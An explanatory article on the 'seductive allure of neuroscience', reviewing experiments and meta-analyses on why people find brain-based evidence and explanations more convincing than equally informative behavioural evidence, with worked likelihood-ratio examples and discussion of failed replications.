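# Why people find brain-based evidence more convincing than equally informative behavioural evidence

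## What does it mean for brain evidence and behavioural evidence to be equally informative?

People tend to find a claim about the mind more convincing when it comes with information about the brain, even if that information is irrelevant. Psychologists call this tendency the seductive allure of neuroscience, a name from *The seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, by Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008). The early experiments were about explanations of psychological findings. In later experiments on diagnosis, laypeople compared a brain test, which measures brain activity, with a behavioural test, which measures an outward response such as gaze, choice or response time. They tended to favour the brain test even when the two tests were equally good at detecting a condition. Whether this preference counts as a bias depends on what "equally good" means.

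Iris Berent, a psychologist at Northeastern University who has run several of these comparisons, gives an example in Scientific American's *People Love the Brain for the Wrong Reasons*. A clinician has to decide whether a patient has autism. Many people with autism find it hard to work out what somebody else believes when it differs from what they themselves know, so the clinician tests for this difficulty. The patient watches a video in which Bob moves Jane's car keys while she isn't looking. Jane then looks for them where she left them. A viewer who understands that Jane falsely believes the keys are still there expects this, while a viewer who assumes she knows about the move expects her to look in the new place and is surprised when she doesn't.

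The clinician can detect that surprise with an eye tracker, which can show that the patient stares at Jane for a long time, or with a brain recording, which can show a spike in activity. Which test is better?

In the case Berent sets up, a brain test and a behavioural test for autism are equally informative. Both tests infer surprise from a signal, trouble with other people's beliefs from that surprise, and autism from that trouble. They differ only in the signal, which is a spike in the brain test and a stare in the behavioural test. The brain test would deserve more trust if the spike tracked surprise more faithfully than the stare does, but Berent stipulates that the two are equivalent.

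A spike in a brain recording is an indirect sign of surprise, like behaviour. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, which researchers use as a stand-in for the activity of neurons. They dispute how good a stand-in it is. Epp and colleagues, in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex* (2025), challenged the usual reading of the signal. In about 40% of the voxels (the small cubes into which a scan divides the brain) where the signal changed significantly, oxygen metabolism changed in the opposite direction, according to the abstract in Neuroscience News. A reanalysis of the same data, *Opposing BOLD signals and oxygen metabolism largely arise from statistical uncertainty*, attributes most of that mismatch to noise in the metabolic estimates. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures the brain's electrical activity instead.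 Researchers can record it alongside gaze, as they did in an experiment described in The Transmitter, in which 61 young people with autism and 40 controls looked at the eyes of a face on a screen.

### Informational value

The informational value of a test result is how much it should change the probability that the patient has the condition. The standard measure is the likelihood ratio, which Deeks and Altman (2004), in *Diagnostic tests 4*, define as the probability of a given result in people who have the disease divided by its probability in people who don't. A ratio of 1 means the result is equally common in both groups, so it should not change the probability that the patient has the condition. The further the ratio is from 1, in either direction, the stronger the evidence.

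Suppose 10% of a clinic's patients have a certain condition. The clinic has a brain test and a behavioural test with the same error rates: each detects 80% of the patients who have the condition and wrongly flags 10% of those who don't. Either test would divide 1,000 patients as follows.

| Result | Have the condition | Do not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Negative | 20 | 810 | 830 |
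| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of the 170 patients with a positive result, 80 have the condition, which is about 47%. The likelihood ratio gives the same answer by a route that works for any starting probability. Deeks and Altman turn the starting probability into odds, multiply by the ratio, and turn the odds back into a probability:

- likelihood ratio of a positive result = 0.80 / 0.10 = 8
- odds before the test = 0.10 / 0.90 = 0.11
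- odds after a positive result = 0.11 × 8 = 0.89
- probability after a positive result = 0.89 / 1.89 = 0.47

The probability of a diagnosis after a positive test depends only on the starting probability and the test's false-positive and false-negative rates, so it doesn't matter whether the result came from a scanner or an eye tracker. If a brain test and a gaze test have the same error rates, a clinician who starts from the same probability but ends up at 47% after a positive gaze test and 60% after a positive brain test has made a mistake with at least one of them.

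A likelihood ratio of 8 is respectable but below 10, which Deeks and Altman give as the usual threshold for strong evidence (or below 0.1 for ruling a disease out). Their own example passes that threshold using only smoking history. Among patients with obstructive airway disease, 28.4% had smoked at least the equivalent of a pack a day for 40 years, against 1.4% of patients without the disease. The likelihood ratio is about 20, which raises a patient's probability of having the disease from 10% to 69%. By this measure, asking a patient about smoking can be more informative than either of the imaginary clinic's tests.

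Real gaze tests for autism do somewhat worse than the imaginary one. *Eye-Tracking-Based Measurement of Social Visual Engagement Compared With Expert Clinical Diagnosis* (2023) covers 475 children between 16 and 30 months old at six US specialty centres. The gaze test detected 71.0% of the children whom experts diagnosed with autism and wrongly flagged 19.3% of the others, a likelihood ratio of about 3.7. Where the experts were certain of their diagnosis, the figures were 78.0% and 14.6%, a ratio of about 5.3. Almost half of the children in the full sample had autism, so a child who tested positive had about a 76% chance of having it. At a clinic where only 10% of the children had autism, the same ratio of 3.7 would give a child who tested positive about a 29% chance. A comparison between a brain test and a behavioural test therefore has to use the same starting probability for both, because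 equally informative tests can look unequal if the condition is more common in one group of patients.

Two tests can also match on a positive result and differ on a negative one. A test that detects 40% of cases and wrongly flags 5% of people without the condition has a likelihood ratio of 8 for a positive result, the same as the tests in the table. But a patient who tests negative on it still has a 6.6% chance of having the condition, compared with 2.4% for the tests in the table. Two tests are fully matched only if every possible result has the same likelihood ratio on both.

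Brain and behavioural evidence are also matched only with respect to a particular question. Berent and Platt (2021), in *Public misconceptions about dyslexia*, described identical twins with the same reading difficulty. One twin took a brain test and the other a behavioural test. Both tests had proper norms, and both results were abnormal. The tests were "exactly matched with respect to their diagnosticity" because each showed only whether the twin had a reading disorder. Neither result shows whether the disorder runs in the family or how severe it is. Someone who infers from the brain test that one twin's disorder is more deeply inherited has gone beyond the evidence, and the inference is odd because identical twins share their genes.

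Berent and Platt matched their tests by describing them to participants as equally good. Experimenters in this field generally have to do this, because no real pair of tests has identical error rates. But a participant can read that two tests are equally good and still suppose that the brain test makes fewer errors. Whether that assumption is reasonable is a separate question from whether people prefer the brain test.

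Two equally informative tests may provide different information, which matters when a clinician can run both. If the two tests in the table make their errors independently, two positive results have a combined likelihood ratio of 64 and raise the patient's probability from 10% to about 88%. If the spike appears whenever the patient stares and never otherwise, the second test only repeats the first, and the probability stays at 47%. An autism experiment reported by Scientific American came close to this second case. Eighteen autistic and 19 neurotypical adults saw a red circle with one eye and a green circle with the other, and indicated which colour they were seeing while the researchers recorded EEG. In both groups, participants reported a change of colour at the moment the EEG showed their brains switching, so their reports alone would have shown how fast their perception switched. A brain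 recording can still be useful in other situations, such as when a patient can't report anything, but then the two measures are no longer equally informative.

### Three claims about the appeal of the brain

Discussions of the seductive allure of neuroscience often run together three claims that need different evidence:

- People rate an explanation more highly when it includes irrelevant neuroscience.
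- People find a claim more convincing when a picture of a brain accompanies it.
- People prefer a brain test to a behavioural test that is equally informative.

Weisberg and colleagues tested the claim about explanations. They gave laypeople, students in a neuroscience course and neuroscience experts short descriptions of psychological phenomena, each followed by an explanation that was either good or bad and either did or did not contain neuroscience. According to *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, a good explanation supplied a mechanism, while a bad one repeated the finding in other words. For instance, "young children learn new words quickly because they are good at picking up vocabulary" is circular, and it stays circular if someone adds that brain areas involved in word learning are active when children learn words. *People’s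 explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* makes the more general point that the neuroscience in the original materials was irrelevant mainly because it restated the description's content in terms of the brain.

Text and images may have different effects, since a brain image could sway people who would ignore a sentence about the frontal lobe, or the reverse. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* therefore reviews them separately. One experiment it describes compared explanations without neuroscience, explanations with irrelevant neuroscience, and explanations with both irrelevant neuroscience and an image. If people rate the illustrated version above the same text without an image, the image must be responsible. *Neuroscience explanations really do satisfy*, a meta-analysis of 60 experiments from 28 publications, also draws this distinction and concludes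 that there is more than one type of effect.

What follows is mainly about the preference for brain tests, a topic that grew out of research on explanations and pictures. Sandoboe and Berent (2021), in *The seductive allure of the brain*, had participants diagnose clinical conditions using matched brain and behavioural tests, with no explanation to judge. Irrelevant neuroscience in an explanation deserves no weight, so any improvement in the ratings is unjustified. But a spike in brain activity is evidence that a patient is surprised, so a clinician should give it some weight, and the error would be to give it *more* weight than a stare with the same likelihood ratio.

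Matched tests also provide a clearer standard for judging people's responses, because both results should change the clinician's confidence in the diagnosis by the same amount. It is harder to say how satisfying an explanation should be, since a sentence about the brain might reasonably reassure a reader that the writer knows the subject, whatever it contributes to the argument. However, the finding from matched tests is narrower. A preference between two diagnostic tests in a short story does not by itself show that people will accept a bad argument because it mentions the amygdala.

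Berent explains the preference with two psychological tendencies, intuitive dualism and essentialism. Intuitive dualism is the tacit sense that the mind is not physical and is distinct from the body. Berent and Platt recount earlier studies in which people expected an exact replica of somebody's body to have the same hair colour but not the same memory of a childhood friend. Essentialism is the intuition that a fixed, inborn essence located in the body makes living things what they are. Young children, for example, expect a pig to take after its biological parents rather than its adoptive ones. Berent and Platt stress that these tendencies are different from the philosophical doctrines of the same names. Even a convinced materialist may still reason like a dualist when judging a patient.

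The experiments report effect sizes, which express the difference between two group averages in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely individual scores spread. Hedges' g is a version that corrects slightly for small samples. If people rate explanations on a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, an effect size of 0.2 is a gap of 0.3 points and one of 0.8 is a gap of 1.2 points. Berent and Platt follow the usual convention and count 0.8 as large. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.8 means the average person in the higher group scores above about 79% of the lower group, compared with about 58% for an effect size of 0.2. An effect size measures how much brain information changes people's judgements, whereas a likelihood ratio measures how much a test result should change them. Even a small effect can therefore be a bias if the brain information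 should not have changed people's judgements at all.

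## Does adding brain information make a claim more convincing?

Weisberg and colleagues wrote explanations for 18 psychological phenomena. One was the "curse of knowledge". In the experiment that showed it, participants saw a list of facts that about half of people know. They said which facts they knew and estimated how many other people would know each one. They overestimated the number for the facts they knew themselves. For example, someone who knew that Hartford is the capital of Connecticut might guess that 80% of people know it, when only 50% do.

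Each phenomenon had a good explanation and a circular one, and each explanation appeared with and without irrelevant neuroscience. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* reprints, slightly edited, the four versions for the curse of knowledge, in which knowing a fact distorts people's estimates of how many others know it. In the good explanation, people have trouble switching their point of view and "mistakenly project their own knowledge onto others". The circular one only restates the finding, saying that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know and "are much better at judging what they themselves know". The neuroscience versions add that, according to brain scans, the curse "happens because of the frontal lobe brain circuitry", which is involved in self-knowledge. Readers learn roughly where in the brain something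 happens, but not why it causes the distortion.

In the original study, 81 novices, 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts rated how satisfying the explanations were on a scale from −3 to +3. Each novice and expert read explanations that either all contained neuroscience or all lacked it. There were too few students to split this way, so each student read both kinds. All three groups preferred good explanations to circular ones. The average rating was 0.88 for good explanations and −0.28 for circular ones.

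Irrelevant neuroscience raised novices' and students' ratings of circular explanations. *Critiquing a Classic*, a Neuroskeptic blog post about the study, puts the gain at about one point, nearly as large as the 1.16-point gap between the average ratings of good and circular explanations. Novices' ratings of good explanations hardly changed. Experts rated circular explanations no higher when neuroscience was added, and they found good explanations less satisfying with it.

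Circular explanations may have gained most because they lacked a cause. A reader who senses that "people are better at judging what they know" doesn't explain much could take the frontal lobe to be the missing cause. A good explanation already gives a cause, so readers don't need the frontal lobe to supply one.

However, the experiment did not isolate the effect of neuroscience. As Neuroskeptic points out, the versions with neuroscience were longer and offered two explanations (one psychological, one neural), while the others offered one. Strictly, the results show that people prefer longer explanations with more jargon. Several later experiments controlled for length and still found that adding neuroscience made explanations more convincing.

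The effect has also appeared in direct replications, though it was smaller. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, repeated the test of circular explanations five times, with a total of 797 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In all five experiments, people who read the neuroscience versions gave higher ratings, by between 0.16 and 0.45 points on a seven-point scale. Pooled with the original result, the gain was 0.40 points (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.57), less than half of the original one-point gain. Individual ratings in the replications had a standard deviation of about one point, so the effect size was also roughly 0.4 standard deviations.

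### Replications with students and experts

A lecturer at the University of Göttingen has used the curse of knowledge in a class on good scientific practice since 2008. Each student gets a slip of paper with one of the four explanations and rates it from −2 to +2. The 887 students who took part up to 2022 gave these average ratings:

| Explanation | Without neuroscience | With neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
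| Good | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Circular | −0.04 | 0.07 |

Adding neuroscience raised the rating of the circular explanation by 0.11 points and lowered the rating of the good one by 0.55. The second- and third-year biology and biochemistry students may have found the sentence about the frontal lobe distracting, as the experts in the original study seem to have done. But the experiment used only one of the 18 phenomena, and each student gave a single rating. The results varied so much from one year's class to the next that the overall pattern settled only after about 400 students, and a lecturer who ran the exercise once, with 50 or 60 students, could have reached almost any conclusion about the effect of neuroscience.

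The same team followed the classroom exercise with a preregistered online study that used all 18 phenomena. The 430 participants ranged from people without a high-school diploma to professors of neuroscience. Each saw up to four phenomena, each with a different type of explanation, and rated the explanations from −3 to +3. The team had hoped for 1,000 participants and included incomplete responses to make up some of the shortfall, but analysing only the complete responses gave much the same results.

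People with less expertise rated an explanation higher when it included irrelevant neuroscience, and this effect shrank as expertise rose. *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* describes the results as broadly comparable to earlier ones.

The coefficients of the statistical model give an idea of the size of the effect. They are in log-odds, which measure how much a feature of an explanation shifts people towards higher ratings:

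- Replacing a circular explanation with a good one was worth 0.70.
- Adding irrelevant neuroscience was worth 0.33 to a participant with average expertise for the sample.
- For a participant whose highest qualification was a high-school diploma, the same model puts the value of the neuroscience at 0.70.
- For a postdoc, lecturer or professor in neuroscience or a related field, it puts the value at −0.53.

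To someone who had only finished high school, a sentence about the brain made an explanation seem better by as much as an actual mechanism did. According to the model, neuroscience stops helping somewhere between a degree in natural science and a doctorate in neuroscience. These estimates for particular groups depend on the assumption that the effect changes by the same amount from each of the six levels of expertise to the next, and some levels had few people (37 participants had no high-school diploma and 33 had a neuroscience PhD).

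The online results differ from the original account in two ways. First, neuroscience did not help circular explanations significantly more than good ones, so the results don't support the idea that it fills a gap. Second, ratings differed between phenomena about as much as they did between good and circular explanations, whereas Weisberg and colleagues had reported that people responded similarly to all 18 phenomena. An experiment that uses only a few phenomena could therefore find a strong effect or none, depending on which ones it uses.

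### What expertise protects against

Neuroscience experts resisted irrelevant neuroscience in both the original experiment and the online one. The students in Weisberg and colleagues' neuroscience class were as susceptible as the novices, so a few weeks of lectures don't seem to be enough to protect people. *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* cites a meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin as confirmation of the effect. Bennett and McLaughlin conclude from their review of the literature that people need at least an undergraduate degree in a relevant subject to resist it. Scientists from other fields still favour explanations with irrelevant neuroscience, while specialists in personnel selection, who know about personality tests, were not swayed by neuroscience in the description of one.

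Experts could resist the appeal of added neuroscience in two ways. They could notice that an explanation is circular, in which case no added sentence would make it convincing, or they could notice that the neuroscience is irrelevant and rate the explanation lower for including it. The online results suggest the second. Those experts were no better than anybody else at telling good explanations from circular ones, and some people with years in academia gave circular explanations two or three points out of a possible three. But the experts rated circular explanations lower when these contained neuroscience, and experts in the original study did the same with good explanations. Irrelevant neuroscience therefore influences experts too, but it lowers their ratings.

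In an earlier experiment on expertise, however, experts rated good explanations 1.53 on average and circular ones −0.66, a much wider gap than laypeople usually show. It is also uncertain whether knowledge of neuroscience is what protects experts. Neuroskeptic notes that the experts in the original study were about seven years older than the other two groups and may have differed from them in education, intelligence and beliefs. The online study has a similar problem because its expertise scale starts with general education and includes neuroscience only at the top.

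Researchers have mostly failed to find other traits that predict who is susceptible. Scores on a test of reflective thinking, a liking for effortful thought and a person's attitude to the field do not reliably predict susceptibility.

### Brain images

Much of the worry about the appeal of neuroscience has been about brain images. The best-known evidence comes from *Seeing is believing*, in which McCabe and Castel (2008) gave 156 undergraduates three short articles about made-up brain-imaging studies. One, "Watching TV is Related to Math Ability", claimed that watching television improves maths skills because television and arithmetic both activate the temporal lobe. The reasoning is poor, since two activities can use the same lobe without one improving the other.

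Each student read one article with a brain image, one with a bar graph and one with no picture. They then rated, on a four-point scale, how much the scientific reasoning in each article made sense. Ratings were highest for the article with the brain image. The bar graph did not raise these ratings, but it made students think an article was better written about as much as the brain image did.

In a second experiment, 128 students compared the brain image with a colourful map of activity across the scalp, which looks equally complicated but less like a brain. The brain image did better again, but the evidence was weak, because the difference was statistically significant only if one assumes in advance that the brain image could not do worse.

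The third experiment used a real BBC article, "Brain Scans Can Detect Criminals", and asked 108 students whether they agreed that brain imaging can be used as a lie detector. Those who saw a brain image beside the article agreed more, by about a quarter of a point on the four-point scale. The effect sizes in the three experiments were 0.26, 0.20 and 0.40, which McCabe and Castel described as small to medium.

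They also called their pictures "informationally equivalent", meaning that a reader could infer the same things from each, but critics soon pointed out that the brain image in the television article gave slightly more information. The bar graph showed how active the temporal lobe was overall, while the brain image also showed which parts of it were active. The article argued from an overlap in brain activity, and two patches of colour in the same place are somewhat better evidence of an overlap than two bars of the same height. Some of the students' preference for the brain image may therefore have been reasonable.

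#### The failed replications

Michael and colleagues wanted to build on the image effect but could not reproduce it. They then ran ten replications of the BBC article experiment with 1,971 people, including Mechanical Turk workers, university students, high-school pupils and members of the public. They chose this experiment because it had produced the largest effect and was the one that simply compared separate groups who read the same article with or without a brain image.

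The differences in average agreement with and without a brain image ranged from −0.06 to 0.32 points on the four-point scale. Only one of the ten, from an experiment with 68 members of the public, was statistically significant. Pooling the ten experiments with the original data gave a difference of 0.07 points, with a confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.14. Average agreement was 2.77 without a brain image, so adding one would raise it to about 2.84. The results of the ten experiments varied no more than one would expect by chance, so it is unlikely that the image had a strong effect on one kind of participant and no effect on another.

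McCabe and Castel gave half of their participants a version of the article in which experts criticised the claim about lie detection. When Michael and colleagues reanalysed the original data, they found that the image had a larger effect with the criticism (0.56) than without it (0.31), although one would expect criticism to weaken the effect. Five replications used the critical version and five used the uncritical one. Neither version produced much of an effect, so the odd pattern in the original data was probably noise.

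Hook and Farah (2013), in *Look Again*, tested a wider range of reactions. If brain images influenced readers as much as commentators feared, they might make research seem not only better reasoned but also more interesting, surprising, innovative and deserving of public money. In the first of three experiments, 180 people read short descriptions of fictional studies with a brain scan, a bar chart or a photograph. The photograph for one description, about obesity and self-control, showed cookies, according to the Cognitive Neuroscience Society.

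The scans made the research seem more interesting than the photographs or charts did, by about eight points out of 100. They also made it seem more innovative and more worthy of funding than the charts did, but not more than the photographs. Ratings of the scientific reasoning did not differ significantly (78 with a scan, 72 with a photograph, 75 with a chart).

Even the effect on interest disappeared in the next two experiments, which used real news stories and larger groups. In the last one, 614 participants rated their agreement with the stories' conclusions on a five-point scale. The average was 3.72 with a brain scan, 3.74 with a photograph and 3.67 with a chart. These experiments give no sign that brain pictures are more convincing than other pictures, but none of them included a version without a picture, so they can't rule out that pictures of any kind help.

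Hook and Farah also tested a popular explanation for the appeal of brain images, that people who think the mind is separate from the body are startled to see a thought show up in the brain. Participants said how far they agreed with statements such as "Each of us has a soul that is separate from the body". Those who agreed were no more affected by brain scans than those who didn't, though they were a little less inclined to accept the stories' conclusions, whichever picture they saw.

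This is evidence against a role for the dualism that people profess. Hook and Farah acknowledge that the questionnaire could have missed intuitive dualism, which is tacit. But they point out that people did not find the research with brain scans more surprising, as they should have if tacit dualism made brain images startling.

#### When people can compare

*Fooled By the Brain* (Schweitzer, Baker and Risko, 2013) explains part of the conflict between these studies. It found no effect of brain images in four experiments, some of which closely repeated the original ones. In a fifth, participants could compare a brain image with another way of showing the data. Those who saw the brain image second rated the version with it higher, with an effect size of 0.5. Those who saw the brain image first rated the two versions about the same (−0.02).

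Everyone in the fifth experiment saw both versions, so being able to compare them is not enough for a brain image to help. The image seems to help when a reader has just seen something similar without one. Perhaps the reader then notices the image as an improvement, or guesses that the experimenter added it for a reason. Either way, the result limits how much brain images are likely to matter in everyday reading, because people rarely read an article first without a brain scan and then with one.

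*Making Sense of Research on the Neuroimage Bias* (Baker, Ware and colleagues, 2017) divides the literature into three waves: early studies that found a bias, later ones that didn't, and newer ones that found it again under certain conditions. Whether participants could compare different kinds of picture also helps explain this pattern. In McCabe and Castel's first two experiments, every student saw more than one kind of picture, while each person in the ten replications saw only one article. However, McCabe and Castel's largest effect came from their third experiment, in which nobody could compare, and that experiment failed to replicate.

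Michael and colleagues replicated the text experiment to test a simpler explanation, that the public has become harder to impress, as the title of ASU News' *Researchers show brain neuroimages have lost 'wow factor'* implies. People were still more satisfied with circular explanations that mentioned the brain, so public scepticism about neuroscience would have to apply to pictures and not to words. Michael and colleagues also raise the possibility that an article about brain scans already contains plenty of neuroscience, so a picture of a brain adds little.

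### How large is the effect overall?

Bennett and McLaughlin's meta-analysis combined 60 experiments with 13,088 observations. It covered text, images and mock trials but excluded experts. The average effect size was 0.25 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.31).

An effect of 0.25 is easy to miss in any one person. If half of the people who read an explanation without neuroscience rate it as good enough to accept, about 60% of those who read it with neuroscience would do so. In a random pair with one reader from each group, the one who read the neuroscience version gives the higher rating about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. This hardly matters for a single reader, but if a newspaper has a million readers, a shift from 50% to 60% means a hundred thousand more people accept the explanation.

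The effect varied widely between experiments, and about 87% of the variation in results came from real differences between them rather than chance. The confidence interval shows only how precisely the 60 experiments estimate the average effect. The prediction interval, which shows where the true effect in a new, similar experiment would probably fall, ran from −0.22 to 0.72. That range extends from brain information making people slightly less impressed to an effect close to what psychologists conventionally call large. Without eight experiments whose results were far from the rest, the average falls to 0.20 and the prediction interval narrows to between 0.00 and 0.40.

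When an experiment had several neuroscience conditions, the meta-analysis used the strongest, such as text with an image instead of text alone. This probably raised the average effect. But when an experiment had both good and circular explanations, it combined them, which would hide a larger effect on the circular ones.

#### Missing studies

Journals are more likely to publish a small study if it finds an effect, which can make the published average too high. A plot of the published results then shows small studies with large effects but few with no effect, and the plot for this literature has that shape. Bennett and McLaughlin also knew of four unpublished studies, including one of their own, and only one of the four had found a significant effect. They concluded that the true average may be lower than 0.25.

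They also calculated that it would take 5,270 unpublished null results to make the average statistically indistinguishable from zero, far more than could plausibly exist. But this only shows that the effect is unlikely to be zero, and a much smaller number of missing studies could still reduce the average from 0.25 to, say, 0.15. The shape of the plot could also have arisen without missing studies, because seven of the 11 smallest studies asked people how satisfying or how good an explanation was, and such questions tend to produce larger effects whatever the size of the study.

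#### Where the effect is stronger

The meta-analysis compared several kinds of experiment, after removing the eight unusual results:

- **Text and images.** Neuroscience in words had a stronger effect than brain images, whose effect was weak. Words and images together did no better on average than images alone, but the results of those experiments varied widely.
- **Comparison.** The effect was 0.28 in experiments where each person saw material both with and without neuroscience, and 0.18 where each person saw only one version.
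- **Satisfaction and agreement.** Among the experiments where each person saw one version, the effect was 0.28 on ratings of satisfaction, quality or understanding, and 0.09 on whether people found the material convincing or agreed with it.

The last comparison most directly tests whether brain information makes a claim more convincing. An effect of 0.09 would raise agreement from 50% to about 54%. On this evidence, irrelevant neuroscience mostly makes people feel they have received a better explanation and does little to change what they believe.

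In one experiment in the meta-analysis, irrelevant neuroscience greatly increased how well people thought they understood a study (an effect size of 0.94) and slightly raised their opinion of its quality, but it did not make them more convinced. They were also no better or worse at spotting the study's flaw. In another experiment with large effects, the researchers told participants that the findings came from solid, replicable research and asked them to judge only the explanations, so participants did not have to decide whether to believe the findings.

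The gap between 0.28 and 0.09 calls for some caution, though. Bennett and McLaughlin divided the experiments this way after looking at the data, and a pattern noticed in the results is weaker evidence than one predicted beforehand. Eleven of the 18 experiments in the agreement group were the original BBC experiment and its ten replications, all of which added a brain image to an article that already discussed brain scans, so the low figure for agreement partly reflects the small effect of images. The other seven experiments had effects between −0.08 and 0.12, which suggests that images don't fully explain the low figure, but seven experiments are limited evidence.

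The materials used in a study may also affect its results. Few people care whether television improves maths skills, and in a laboratory they may politely agree with an article about it whether or not it mentions the brain. Outside the laboratory, people encounter neuroscience in advertisements and in arguments about issues they care about. In one experiment, neuroscientific evidence appealed to people when it supported their existing opinion but not when it contradicted that opinion. Mock jury studies, which ask for a verdict or a sentence instead of a rating, have produced mixed results.

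#### Why 0.25 is not the size of the preference for brain tests

The meta-analysis did not include Sandoboe and Berent's or Berent and Platt's experiments, because these did not measure the outcomes it covered, such as satisfaction with an explanation, agreement with an article or a jury's verdict. Its average therefore does not directly measure how strongly people prefer a brain test to an equally informative behavioural test. That preference could be weaker than 0.25 or much stronger.

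The comparisons within the meta-analysis give some reason to expect a stronger effect in Berent and Platt's story of the twins. The story puts a brain test next to a behavioural test, and neuroscience influences people more when they have something to compare it with. The story also describes the tests in words, which have more effect than pictures. On the other hand, a diagnosis is a judgement about what is true of a patient, and irrelevant neuroscience has had very little influence on people's judgements of what is true, although a brain test is relevant to a diagnosis.

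## What happens when a brain test and a behavioural test are matched?

Sandoboe and Berent ran four experiments to test whether laypeople's preference for a brain test over a matched behavioural test depends on the trait being diagnosed. They distinguish cognitive (in their term, "epistemic") traits, which consist in knowing, believing or thinking, from noncognitive traits, such as sensations, motor plans and emotions. They predicted that this preference would be stronger for cognitive traits, because thoughts seem less physical than sensations.

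### Two tests for autism

Berent's article in Scientific American illustrates the comparison with two autism cases. One is the video about Jane's keys, and in the other the clinician tests for hypersensitivity to sound, which makes people with autism easily distracted by noise. In both cases, gaze or brain activity can reveal the trait.

| Trait | Behavioural test | Brain test | Response of laypeople |
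|---|---|---|---|
| Trouble with other people's beliefs (cognitive) | A long stare at Jane | A spike in activity | Most favour the brain test |
| Hypersensitivity to sound (noncognitive) | Eye movements that reveal distraction | More activity when there is a noise | A far weaker preference for the brain test |

Both cases concern autism and offer a choice between gaze and brain activity, so only the trait differs. This helps to distinguish a special attitude to thoughts from a general faith in brain recordings.

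Suppose a participant reads that both tests have a likelihood ratio of 8 but assumes that the brain test raises half as many false alarms. For that participant, the brain test has a ratio of 16, so a positive result raises a patient's probability of autism from 10% to 64% instead of 47%. The participant will prefer the brain test, but has the same reason to prefer it for sounds as for beliefs. General faith in brain recordings therefore can't explain why the preference is stronger for beliefs.

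In both Experiments 1 and 2, people preferred brain tests more strongly when the trait was cognitive. Berent, summarizing several of her laboratory's studies, reports that people thought the brain test was more informative in every case. So there seem to be two results to explain: a general preference for brain tests and an extra preference when the trait is cognitive. The general preference might only mean that people overrate brain technology.

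The extra preference could still have an ordinary cause, because gaze may look like better evidence of distraction than of surprise. Eyes darting towards a noise are almost the distraction itself. A long stare at Jane might mean surprise, or that the patient is bored or likes her coat. A participant who ignored the claim that the tests were equal could sensibly trust gaze more in the sound case, and would then show the same pattern as someone with intuitions about immaterial minds. A layperson may not know that a spike in brain activity is just as ambiguous as a stare.

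*Davinci the Dualist*, a paper on whether a language model has dualist intuitions, reviews earlier experiments in which people judged thoughts less likely to show up in the brain than sensations, motor plans and emotions. It seems to follow that participants who chose a test based on what they thought a scanner could detect should have trusted the brain test *less* for thoughts.

A test can miss most cases and still be very informative when it comes out positive. If a spike appeared in 20% of people with autism and 1% of everyone else, its likelihood ratio would be 20. Someone who thinks scanners rarely detect a thought might still be impressed when one does. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to ask participants how often they expect each test to miss a case and how often they expect it to give a false alarm.

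### Do thoughts seem less material?

Sandoboe and Berent's explanation assumes that laypeople see cognitive traits as less material than noncognitive ones. Experiment 3 confirmed that participants perceive cognitive traits as immaterial. Without this result, it would be unclear whether participants agreed with the researchers about which traits are immaterial.

It is hard to measure how material a trait seems to people, because many educated adults will say, if asked directly, that all mental life happens in the brain. Berent's related work uses less direct questions, such as whether a trait would carry over to an exact replica of a person's body and whether it would show up in the person's brain. Answers to the brain question might partly reflect what participants have read about neuroscience.

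In *The “Hard Problem of Consciousness” Arises from Human Psychology*, participants considered Mary, a character in a philosophical thought experiment who knows all the science of colour but has never seen any. Those who located Mary's first experience of colour in her brain also tended to expect noncognitive traits to appear in a replica of somebody's body. Participants' answers about Mary did not correlate significantly with their expectations about cognitive traits. Answers to both questions therefore seem to reflect a shared intuition that covers sensations but not thoughts.

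In Experiment 4, the less material a trait seemed, the more surprise it caused and the more strongly people preferred the brain test. This pattern of preference would be expected if immateriality matters, and the result doesn't depend on dividing traits into two groups. Sandoboe and Berent suggest that the surprise may reflect discomfort at the idea of an immaterial mind affecting a physical body.

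But traits that seem less material also differ in other ways. A false belief is harder to observe in behaviour than a reaction to a noise, and inferring a belief from a stare takes more steps of reasoning. If people prefer brain tests for traits that are hard to observe, the preference would rise with immateriality even if immateriality did not cause it. A better test would vary how material the same trait seems. For example, one group could read that a patient's worry is a tightness in the chest, and another that it is a recurring thought. If the explanation is right, the group that read about a thought should prefer the brain test more.

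Berent and Sansiveri (2025), from the same laboratory, later cited these experiments in *Are You a Closet Dualist?* as showing that dualism is linked to the appeal of circular explanations that mention the brain. That link is plausible, but the participants in these experiments were making diagnoses, not rating explanations. People might prefer brain tests for one reason and like explanations that mention the brain for another.

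### An MRI scan against a cognitive test

Geoffrey and Cynthia Munro (2014) also compared brain evidence with behavioural evidence, in an experiment they summarise in *Soft vs Hard Psychological Science in the Courtroom* (The Jury Expert, 2015). They used a story about a politician who has been in trouble for ethical violations. An ethics committee wants an expert to find out whether cognitive problems prevent him from doing his job. If they do, he has to resign, and a governor from the opposing party will appoint his replacement.

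The participants were 106 students who had already told the researchers which party they supported and how strongly. All of them read that the expert had reviewed the politician's medical history. Half read that the expert had also given him verbal or pencil-and-paper cognitive tests, and the other half read that the expert had also obtained an MRI scan of his brain. The scan was structural, showing the brain's anatomy and not its activity. In both versions, the expert concluded that the politician had Alzheimer's disease and that his symptoms would continue and interfere with his duties.

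Participants who read about the MRI scan rated the evidence as stronger and more convincing, reliable, valid, objective and relevant than those who read about the cognitive tests did. When asked to pick the description that best fitted their opinion, 69.8% of the MRI group (37 of 53) chose "strong and convincing", compared with 39.6% of the cognitive-test group (21 of 53). In the cognitive-test group, 13 people called the evidence subjective, eight called it unreliable and six called it irrelevant. Nobody in the MRI group called the scan unreliable, according to Jarrett (2015), in *People are quicker to dismiss evidence from psychology than neuroscience*.

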